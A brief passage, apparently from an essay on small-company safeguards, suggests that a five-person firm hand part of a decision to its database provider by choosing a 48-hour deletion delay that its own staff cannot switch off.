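In a company of five people, everyone may be waiting for the result, so nobody is well placed to say no. The company could hand part of the decision to its database provider by choosing a 48-hour deletion delay that its own staff can't switch off.
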